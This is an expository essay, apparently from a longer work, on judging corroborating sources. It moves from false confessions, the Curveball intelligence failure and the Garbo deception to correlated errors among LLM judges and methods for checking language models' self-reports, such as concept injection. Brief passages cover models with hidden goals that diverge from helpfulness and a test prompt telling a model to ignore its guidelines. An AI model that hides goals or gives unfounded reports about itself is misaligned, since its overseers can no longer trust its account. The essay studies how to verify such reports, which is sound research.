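One false confession can lead to others. Sixteen of the 26 more recent false confessions came from cases in which several people confessed and implicated one another. In Chicago, four teenagers each confessed that all four of them had sexually assaulted a woman whom police had found strangled, though each gave a different order of events. DNA from the body excluded all four. Courts convicted them anyway, and the judge in one trial remarked that the case was "all a confession". In 2010 new tests pointed to Johnny Douglas,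 a convicted murderer whom police had met at the scene on the day they found the body. The DNA, the one source that no interrogator could have influenced, had correctly excluded the teenagers from the start, but the judges gave it less weight than four confessions that supported one another.

Garrett's main remedy is to record the whole interrogation, so that a court can see who mentioned each fact first. Recording only the final statement doesn't help, because by then the suspect has learned the details. Only one of the 66, Johnny Williams, seems to have had a complete recording. Officers falsely told him that they had him on video and that his DNA matched. He gave in and said "I guess I did it", but he could not describe what he had done. One case is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if the details usually come from the police.

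### Where did the report first arise?

Intelligence analysts seldom meet the people whose reports they read, so they can easily mistake one source for several. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. They attributed this to multiple sources, but they relied mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, whom the National Security Archive (2007) identifies as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let the Americans talk to him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency issued almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

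Three other people had supplied one report each. An asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable weapons plants, then retracted the claim in October 2003. Another man came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged that he was making things up, and the DIA issued a warning about him in May 2002. But the agency did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The fourth source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. Little else about this source is public.

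Analysts thought they had other support for Curveball's account. Satellite images showed buildings where he had placed them, and American contractors found that his design would work. But a CIA officer objected in December 2002 that the images proved only that he had been to the site, and a design can work without anyone having built it. One allied service had doubts about his reliability but was inclined to believe much of what he said, and its information also came from him.

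After the invasion, troops found two trailers that looked like the mobile plants. Curveball recognised some of the parts in photographs, so analysts were relying on him to identify the evidence that was meant to confirm his own story. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

Curveball had claimed he was present in 1998 when an accident at one of the plants killed 12 people, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq then. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why a six-foot wall stood across the route he had described for the trailers. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but analysts had discounted it, speculating that the Iraqis had built it to deceive satellites. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

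The belief that other sources existed also made people less careful with this one. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service handling Curveball warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. The officer passed the warning on but didn't think it mattered much, because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He learned that Curveball was the main source only around the time of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

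No one has shown that Curveball and the others copied one another, and the CIA found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached Curveball. In circular reporting, strictly speaking, a single report reaches the analyst by several routes and seems to confirm itself. The Los Angeles Times described an example from the same period in *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die*, concluding that a series of apparently separate reports about Iraq buying uranium from Niger came from one set of forged papers that Rocco Martino, an Italian former spy, was trying to sell.

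A foreign service sent the CIA three reports based on the forgeries between October 2001 and March 2002. Martino offered the forgeries to the French and later to an Italian journalist, who gave copies to the American embassy in Rome. An American official said that people had not realised it was "the same bad information coming in different doors". British officials maintained that they had more than one source and had not seen the forgeries until March 2003, but they refused to show the CIA their evidence. If they were right, the newspaper's conclusion may not hold for everything the British knew.

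The forged agreement also matched a real event, an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in 1999, which impressed some analysts. French intelligence recognised the connection with Martino because the CIA's questions had become specific enough to match his papers. Jacques Baute of the International Atomic Energy Agency exposed the forgery after a few days, using a web search. A letter supposedly written by Niger's president in 2000 referred to the constitution of 1965, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999.

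Analysts can guard against both mistakes by tracing each report to the person who first made it, and counting those people instead of the reports. When a source proves false, they also need to find every later document that relied on him. The DIA has since begun attaching its warnings to the original reports, but in 2005 the American agencies still had no system that showed which sources a finished assessment relied on.

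### Who controls the source?

Reports traced to different authors still have a single source if one person or group decides what they all say. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers had what seemed to be a productive network of spies in Britain, and they could check one spy's reports against another's. But MI5, the British security service, controlled the spies. It had caught some of them and persuaded them to change sides, and others had volunteered. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee decided what they could tell the Germans. MI5 quotes the committee's chairman, the historian J. C. Masterman, as writing that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

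The committee expected the Germans to compare reports, so it kept the agents from contradicting one another on important or easily checked facts. A contradiction would have made the Germans distrust one or both of the agents. The committee also kept their reports from being too similar. Someone who controls all the witnesses can arrange the small differences between accounts that investigators often take as a sign that witnesses have not rehearsed.

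The most successful agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he persuaded the Germans to send him to England, went to Lisbon instead, and wrote reports on Britain with the help of a guidebook. He came to London in April 1942 and worked with an MI5 officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 they had invented 27 sub-agents, among them an indiscreet American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist in Swansea. MI5 staff also wrote letters in English to the Germans under the name of another sub-agent, a Venezuelan in Glasgow. Garbo's German handlers thought the sub-agents were different people in different places with different access, but Pujol and Harris were behind all of them.

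MI5 also built Garbo a record of accurate reports. In November 1942 he sent the Germans a letter reporting that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 had the letter postmarked before the Allied landings in North Africa but timed it to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans told him that his last reports had been "magnificent". Such a record is normally a reason to believe an informant, but MI5 built this one so that the Germans would believe a later lie.

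On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo falsely reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come further north, in the Pas de Calais. Other MI5 agents supported the story with details about an American army group in south-east England, whose 11 divisions did not exist. The Germans kept 21 divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. MI5 is hardly a neutral judge of its own success, and Hitler already expected an attack there, which made the agents' task easier. But the Germans could not have discovered the deception by comparing these agents' reports, because MI5 controlled them all.

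The Germans needed a source that MI5 could not reach. For much of the war the British assumed the Germans had one, and Masterman later thought this assumption had made the committee more cautious than necessary. German intelligence made the problem worse by letting each officer recruit and run his own agents. The officer's standing depended on his agents, so the person who knew an agent best was usually also his keenest defender. A reviewer with no stake in the agent might have been more sceptical. The British used secret sources of their own, rather than their agents, to check whether the deception was working. Those sources showed that Berlin was receiving the reports and believing them.

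### Does the source exist?

Garbo's sub-agents were imaginary, but Garbo himself was real and in touch with the Germans. On 28 January 2019, police in Houston raided a house relying on an informant who did not exist. Gerald Goines, a narcotics officer, had sworn that his informant had bought heroin at 7815 Harding Street the evening before, and a judge gave him a warrant to enter without knocking. Officers broke down the door and shot a dog, and in the gunfight that followed they killed the couple who lived there, Dennis Tuttle and Rhogena Nicholas. Reason's *Houston Narcotics Cop Who Instigated a Deadly Drug Raid Is Charged* reports that police found no evidence of drug dealing.

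The police seemed to have several grounds for suspecting the couple. On 8 January a woman named Garcia had made emergency calls, saying that her daughter was in the house and that the residents were drug dealers with machine guns. Federal prosecutors later charged her with making it all up, according to the Justice Department. A second officer, Steven Bryant, backed Goines's account of the informant, according to the John T. Floyd Law Firm's *Corruption in HPD Narcotics Unit Continues to Reverberate*. A mother, an informant and two officers appeared to agree, but the mother's story was false and the informant did not exist.

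Goines kept changing his story when investigators asked for the informant's name. He had been shot in the face and could not speak, so he answered in writing from hospital. According to the federal indictment, he named one informant as the buyer on 30 January and a different one on 31 January, then claimed on 13 February that he had bought the drugs himself. He eventually admitted there was no informant, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. In 2024 a jury convicted him of two murders, and he was sentenced to 60 years.

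In *Aguilar*, Justice Goldberg described how two officers could pass off a hunch as a tip, but Goines did not need a second officer to get his warrant. His word was important in other cases too. ABC13, a Houston television station, reports that he was the main investigator in 441 criminal cases between 2008 and 2019, and the only witness in 164 of them. After the raid, prosecutors dropped several dozen pending cases and began to review more than 2,200 that he or Bryant had handled.

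The remedy is for someone other than the handler to meet the informant. New York's highest court adopted a version of this in *People v. Darden* (1974). If the police lacked sufficient grounds without the informant's information, and the defence challenges them to identify him, the judge can question him in private. His name stays secret, but the judge learns whether he exists and whether he said what the police claim. The hearing happens only after the search, when a defendant asks the court to exclude the evidence, so it could not have saved Tuttle and Nicholas, but a supervisor who insisted on meeting the informant before the raid might have.

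## How much agreement between sources is worth

Several independent reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger would have been strong evidence, but copies of one forgery were no stronger evidence than the forgery itself. Many sources are only partly independent, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much their agreement strengthens the evidence.

### From one source to two

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of a language model's claims about its own reasoning are true. Investigators check the claims against a source, perhaps a probe, that confirms 80 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the source confirms 160 of the 200 true ones and 80 of the 800 false ones. Of the 240 confirmed claims, 160 are true, so a confirmed claim has about a 67 per cent chance of being true.

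The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Investigators multiply their starting odds by this ratio. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and eight times that is 2 to 1, which is 67 per cent again. A source that confirmed every claim would never miss a true one, but its ratio would be 1, so its confirmation would leave the odds unchanged.

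A second source with the same error rates then checks the 240 claims that the first confirmed. If the two sources are independent, the second confirms 80 per cent of the 160 true claims, which is 128, and 10 per cent of the 80 false ones, which is 8. Of the 136 claims that both confirm, 94 per cent are true. The odds that a claim is true have risen from 1 to 4 before any check, to 2 to 1 after one confirmation and 16 to 1 after two.

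This calculation relies on conditional independence. Among true claims, the second source must confirm just as often whether or not the first one did, and the same must hold among false claims. Two good sources that meet this condition still agree more often than chance, because both respond to the truth. In the example, the second source confirms 24 per cent of all claims but 57 per cent of those the first has confirmed, because more of those are true.

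### Sources that make the same mistakes

Two sources can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two sources accept the same false claim. They show that its rate depends only on the two sources' error rates and the correlation between their errors.

The derivation is short. Take only the false claims. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first source accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second source. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both sources accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance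 divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent sources would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. FA can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the sources can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong.

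In the example both error rates on false claims are 10 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, FA is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for independent sources. Put another way, when one source wrongly accepts a claim, the other accepts it too 55 per cent of the time instead of 10. The same correlation on true claims raises the share that both confirm from 64 to 72 per cent. For 1,000 claims the results are:

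| Sources that confirm the claim | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Chance that a confirmed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Two, with independent errors | 128 | 8 | 94% |
| Two, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 144 | 44 | 77% |
| Two, with every error shared | 160 | 80 | 67% |

When the sources share every error, the second could not have disagreed with the first, so its agreement adds nothing. Shared errors on false claims account for nearly all the loss in the value of agreement. If errors were correlated at 0.5 only on true claims, the chance that a claim reported by both sources is true would be 95 per cent, compared with 74 per cent if they were correlated only on false claims.

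Overlap can matter a great deal even when both sources are accurate. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two sources that accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims. If the sources are independent, both accept 0.5 per cent of false claims, but with overlap this could be as high as 5 per cent. Accuracy can also make up for overlap. If the second source's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, both accept 3.8 per cent of false claims. That is slightly better than the 4 per cent they would both accept if the second source were independent but accepted 40 per cent of false claims.

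Investigators who choose a second source only for its independence can therefore end up with a worse check. To do better, they need to estimate the correlation, which usually requires a set of claims whose truth they already know. Gorbett and colleagues used such sets and found average correlations between 0.25 and 0.42 for language models and probes that judged the same statements.

### Nine judges and about two votes

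For larger groups, statisticians use the effective number of sources, which is how many fully independent sources would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Suppose that each of k measurements has variance V, the usual measure of random error, and that each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is kV for the measurements themselves plus k(k − 1)ρV for the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average, V(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. An average of n independent measurements would have variance V/n. The two are equal when

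n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent ones. Each further source with the same correlation adds less, and their combined worth can never exceed 1/ρ, so any number of sources correlated at 0.5 is worth at most two independent ones. The formula describes the error in an average, so it is only a rough guide to how far to change one's mind. In the running example, treating the pair as 1.33 independent sources gives 80 per cent, but the exact answer is 77 per cent.

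In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to language models that act as judges. Developers often use such models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel, hoping its members will correct one another. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judged 1,000 pairs of short texts, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's label as correct.

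The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9 per cent of the time. If the judges had been independent, it would have been right almost 100 per cent of the time. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of the other pairs. A user would probably trust such a panel most when all nine judges agree, but about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, and no one could have told which from the votes.

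Changing the procedure did little. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose to 0.456. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed less than 1 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because its votes mostly repeated other judges' mistakes.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a judge that sided with a large minority counted as wrong. But this can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same label. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 1.99. All these tests involved judging text, so they don't show that the figure of 2.18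 applies to panels that check self-reports, where the correlation could be lower or higher.

The judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be more accurate, but they are not necessarily more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

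### Twenty-seven programs written separately

An obvious remedy is to build the sources separately. Software engineers tried this long before language models existed and called it N-version programming. Several people write the same program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the answer most of them give. The Airbus A310 used two such programs for its wing slats and flaps, with backup procedures if they disagreed. The method should be very reliable if separately written programs fail independently.

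Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

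Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. A shared university could not explain this, since every common fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then appeared in programs from both universities.

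The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. Some students had made the same mistake of forgetting one of these two possibilities. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Two programs can't falsely agree more often than the better one fails, so false agreement between these two had reached its upper limit.

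In other cases the students had made different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, say that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. Certain inputs were hard to handle, and the programs went wrong on them in different ways. Two sources can therefore be wrong about the same cases without having copied from each other, because those cases are hard for both.

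Agreement between separately written programs still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected the system to be about 40 times as reliable as it was.

Critics argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this by experiment, and that a NASA study of 20 programs, written under a process much like the one the critics favoured, had also found that failures were not independent. Both experiments used fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result holds for all software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that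 people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply.

*Robustness and Independent Evidence*, a paper in the philosophy of science, draws a similar distinction between evidence that rests on different materials, assumptions or theories and evidence that is probabilistically independent. It argues that the first kind of independence is not enough. Investigators who use a probe and an activation reader on the same model have different methods, but they still have to find out whether the two are wrong about the same claims. This gets harder as the sources become more reliable. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software.

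### Asking the same source twice

If a second source is hard to find, investigators may wonder whether to use the first one again. According to a philosophical principle called the variety-of-evidence thesis, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to this principle.

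In their model, an instrument either works perfectly or is a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the facts, and the investigator does not know which. In one of their examples, the instrument has a 20 per cent chance of working, and a randomiser gives a positive report 20 per cent of the time. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent. The instruments test for a result that occurs 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. Two positive reports of that result raise the probability of the hypothesis to 77 per cent if they come from separate instruments and to 80 per cent if they come from the same one.

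The single instrument does better because the second report is also a test of the instrument. A randomiser gives two positive reports in a row only 4 per cent of the time, so after two the chance that the instrument works has risen from 20 to 76 per cent. Separate instruments have each given only one report, so the chance that a given one works rises only to 46 per cent. If r is the chance that an instrument works and a is the chance that a randomiser gives a positive report, the single instrument does better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than one half. This happens when investigators initially have little trust in their instruments and a randomiser would seldom give a positive report.

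This result depends on treating an unreliable source as a randomiser. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argued that unreliable sources are better thought of as systematically biased, like a bathroom scale that reads too high every morning. If an unreliable source always gives the same answer, a second report from it adds nothing, and two independent sources are always better than one source reporting twice.

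Claveau also considered partly independent sources and found that a little more independence could sometimes weaken the support for a hypothesis. This happened only when each source had less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) traced these cases to inconsistencies in how Claveau had measured partial independence, and they disappear with a simpler measure.

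Other exceptions are harder to remove. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider reports about different consequences of the hypothesis. In one example, the source is 75 per cent likely to be reliable and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent. Each consequence occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true, and almost never if it is false. Two positive reports about the same consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis to 79 per cent, but positive reports about two different consequences raise it only to 67 per cent. The two consequences are unlikely to have both occurred, so the second report suggests that the source is biased towards yes. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

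Which of these models fits a language model's self-report depends on how the report might be wrong. The software usually picks each token partly by chance, so a model that is guessing will tend to give different answers when investigators repeat the question. Repetition can therefore expose a guess, as Bovens and Hartmann describe, but not a stock description that the model learned from human text. Claude would probably say that it carried the one however many times someone asked, which would make it the kind of source Claveau had in mind.

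### Why a surprising detail helps

The reasoning about the travel plans in *Gates*, which few people could have guessed, also applies when two sources agree on an unusual detail. Mistaken sources will often agree on a vague claim by accident, but a specific claim can be wrong in many ways, so two mistaken sources are unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

To see this in the running example, suppose the claim names one particular method out of many that the model might have used. Its starting probability is 2 per cent instead of 20. But a source is also less likely to name that method by mistake, say 1 per cent of the time instead of 10, and still names it 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80. One source raises the probability of the claim to 62 per cent, slightly less than before. Two independent sources raise it to over 99 per cent, which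 is higher than they raised the vague claim, even though the specific claim started out ten times less likely.

The sources have to produce the detail themselves. If investigators ask a second language model whether the first carried the one, they have supplied the detail in the question, as the police apparently did with McCollum and Brown. If both sources got the detail from the same place, the second adds no evidence, and the claim stays at 62 per cent however specific it is.

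Agreement on a detail also counts for less when a mistaken source is likely to produce that detail. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, where random choice would give a third. Carrying the one is a specific procedure, but it is also the usual explanation of addition, so two mistaken sources could easily both give it. If two tools each reported, unprompted, an estimate near 92 and a separate look-up of the last digit, a shared habit would be a much less plausible explanation for their agreement.

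## First step: state the claim and ask how the model could know

The police in *Lalor* had good evidence that Lalor sold cocaine, but not that he kept it in his apartment, which was the claim they needed to support. Investigators can likewise mistake evidence for one claim about a language model for evidence of another. Suppose a model turns down a request and explains, "I felt uneasy about the user's motives, so I said no." The sentence makes at least three claims: that the model represented the user's motives as bad, that it was in a state properly called unease, and that this state caused the refusal. A probe that finds a representation of bad motives supports only the first. So investigators should begin by splitting a self-report into single claims and writing down what would have to be going on in the model for each to be true.

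| Subject of the claim | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| What a state contains | "I am thinking about bread" | The model's activations represent bread at that moment |
| What caused an answer | "I chose B because it was cheaper" | With a different price, the model would have chosen differently |
| A standing preference | "I care more about price than noise" | Over many choices, price has more influence than noise |
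| A hidden goal | "I want a high score from the grader" | The goal guides what the model does, even where helpfulness would lead elsewhere |
| A feeling | "I am in pain" | The model is in a state that works like pain and, on some readings, feels like something |
| An absence | "I have no hidden goals" | No such state exists anywhere in the model |

Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. Researchers can put a representation of bread into a model, or train a preference into it, so they know the right answer when they ask the model about it. They can test a claimed cause, such as a price, by changing it and asking again. Claims about feelings are harder to test, because experiments can show whether a state represents pain and changes behaviour, but there is no accepted test for whether it feels like anything. Claims of absence are the most awkward to test. Finding one hidden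 goal refutes "I have no hidden goals", but no search of a large network is complete, so a search that finds nothing supports the claim only to the extent that it would probably have found a hidden goal if there were one.

### Where the words come from

Investigators can also ask why a model produces a particular sentence about itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) takes two conditions from the philosophy of testimony. The reference condition requires the "I" in a report to refer to the system that produced it. The causation condition requires the report to be connected to the state it describes. For example, a remark about the weather is evidence about the weather only if the weather is part of why the speaker made it.

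Šekrst traced how two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, learned to make statements about themselves. Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining on a large body of text, which produces a base model that can only continue a text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example dialogues between a user and an assistant. Many developers add preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the preferred one. Šekrst gave the models the same 40 test items at 66 points during pretraining, tested OLMo 2 again after each later stage, and counted telltale phrases in the training texts.

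The base models rarely wrote as an AI. A Pythia model did so in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all 62 to be accidents. The OLMo 2 base model did so more often, but 74 per cent of those cases came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's pretraining text, and it occurs about once in every 3.6 billion tokens of a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text. It occurs more than 2,000 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. The developers chose those dialogues, so the stock denial reflects their decision.

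The finished OLMo 2 model's account of itself changed with the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When Šekrst demanded a one-word answer without hedging, it gave 15 denials and nine claims to be conscious. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. When asked to write a diary entry "as yourself", it nearly always described a human day, with details such as birdsong or a jog in the park.

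Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The people who write example dialogues and rank answers see only text, so nothing in training ties either answer to the model's internal states. A model could give the stock denial whatever its internal states were, just as an officer could have used the wording of the affidavit in *Aguilar* whatever the informant had seen.

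The largest model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants have. Someone could also argue that "I" in an assistant's answer refers to the deployed system whatever the answer is, and Šekrst does not dispute this. More importantly, an answer can come from training and still depend on the state it describes. Šekrst accepts that developers could in principle make a trained policy depend on a state. To find out whether they have, deliberately or not, researchers need to change the state while keeping the text the same.

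### Putting a thought into a model

Jack Lindsey, first author of the study that traced Claude's addition, introduced concept injection, an experiment of this kind, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To inject "bread", the researcher first gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the activations at one layer just before the reply. The researcher then does the same with many other words and subtracts the average of their activations from the activations for bread. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents bread as opposed to words in general.

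In a new conversation, the researcher explains that someone may inject thoughts into the model's activations, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, the software changes the activations h at the chosen layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. On control trials the model gets the same text and no injection. If its answers differ systematically between the two, the injection must be the cause.

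A trial counts as a success if the model says it detects a thought and names the right concept. It must also notice the thought before the concept appears in its reply, since otherwise it could work out the answer by reading its own words. Naming the concept is not enough on its own. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without having noticed anything. Asking whether it detects a thought is a better test because an injected concept such as bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes".

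Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's publicly released Claude models made no false claims of detection in 100 control trials. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was plainly no, and the models did not say yes more often. In another version, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of the injections.

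These figures make the model's "yes" much stronger evidence than its "no". With zero false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so a successful report multiplies the odds of an injection by at least 20 divided by 3, or about 7. If every failed trial is counted as a "no", a "no" multiplies the odds by about 0.8, which would lower an even chance of an injection only to 44 per cent. Both figures apply to the best setting and to a prompt that told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Lindsey tested no Claude model newer than Opus 4.1, and later ones may do better or worse.

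Even a successful answer can be partly invented. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey had no evidence that this part of the answer depended on anything inside the model. In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for having thought of it. Its answer about intent depended on its earlier activations, as a grounded report should, but the reason was made up.

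### Detecting a thought without identifying it

An informant may know that something is going on at an address without knowing what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54 per cent of injections but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials. Llama's best figures were 32 and 13 per cent. Neither model falsely claimed to detect an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

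The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect a disturbance and then guess its content, and that correct answers come mainly from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept. In a further test, they had the model say the injected word just before the question. This helped it name the concept much more than detect the injection, as one would expect if naming and detection worked differently.

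Lederman and Mahowald also found that many of Qwen's claims to detect an injection were unreliable. At many layers, injection made Qwen answer yes just as often when they asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, a strong injection led Qwen in 29 per cent of trials to say it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think part of the effect is real, because Qwen claimed to detect its own injection more often than it gave any of these absurd answers.

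Investigators therefore need to ask about the basis of knowledge for each part of a report. A model may have some basis for reporting that something is unusual but almost none for reporting what it is. Numeric ratings have the same problem. *Don't Ask* (2026) showed that a model's rating of one internal state often tracks a different state more closely than the one it is meant to rate.

### Strange prompts and silent models

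The claim that something is unusual also needs checking. In Lindsey's trials, the model's situation was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so a model that could detect only strangeness would have scored just as well as one that could detect the alteration itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated strangeness from alteration by adding trials with a strange prompt and no injection. One prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

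Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both passed a version of Lindsey's test, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they often reported an injection when given only the strange prompt. Singh and colleagues then had them choose among "no intervention", a manipulated text, and manipulated activations. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention" whatever had happened.

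Singh and colleagues also argue that detecting injections would not be enough to show introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states *as* its states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would be right very often without representing them that way. This objection matters less for corroboration, because the rule's reports would still be grounded, and investigators could use them much like thermometer readings. The strange prompts are a more serious problem because they show that a model with no false alarms on ordinary text can have a high false-alarm rate on odd text, and people often question models about their internals in odd conversations.

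Other models have done no better than chance at reporting changes to their internals. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether their computation had changed. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs on two models of about 7 billion parameters, a run with a real change had a 50.07 per cent chance of getting a higher "something changed" score than a run without one, where guessing gives 50.

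The information was available to the models. A probe on the same activations identified the changes with 75 per cent accuracy in one model and 96 per cent in the other. After training on examples, a version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly classified all of 200 new trials, half of which included a change. Without that training, Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it was noticeably less confident in that answer when something had.

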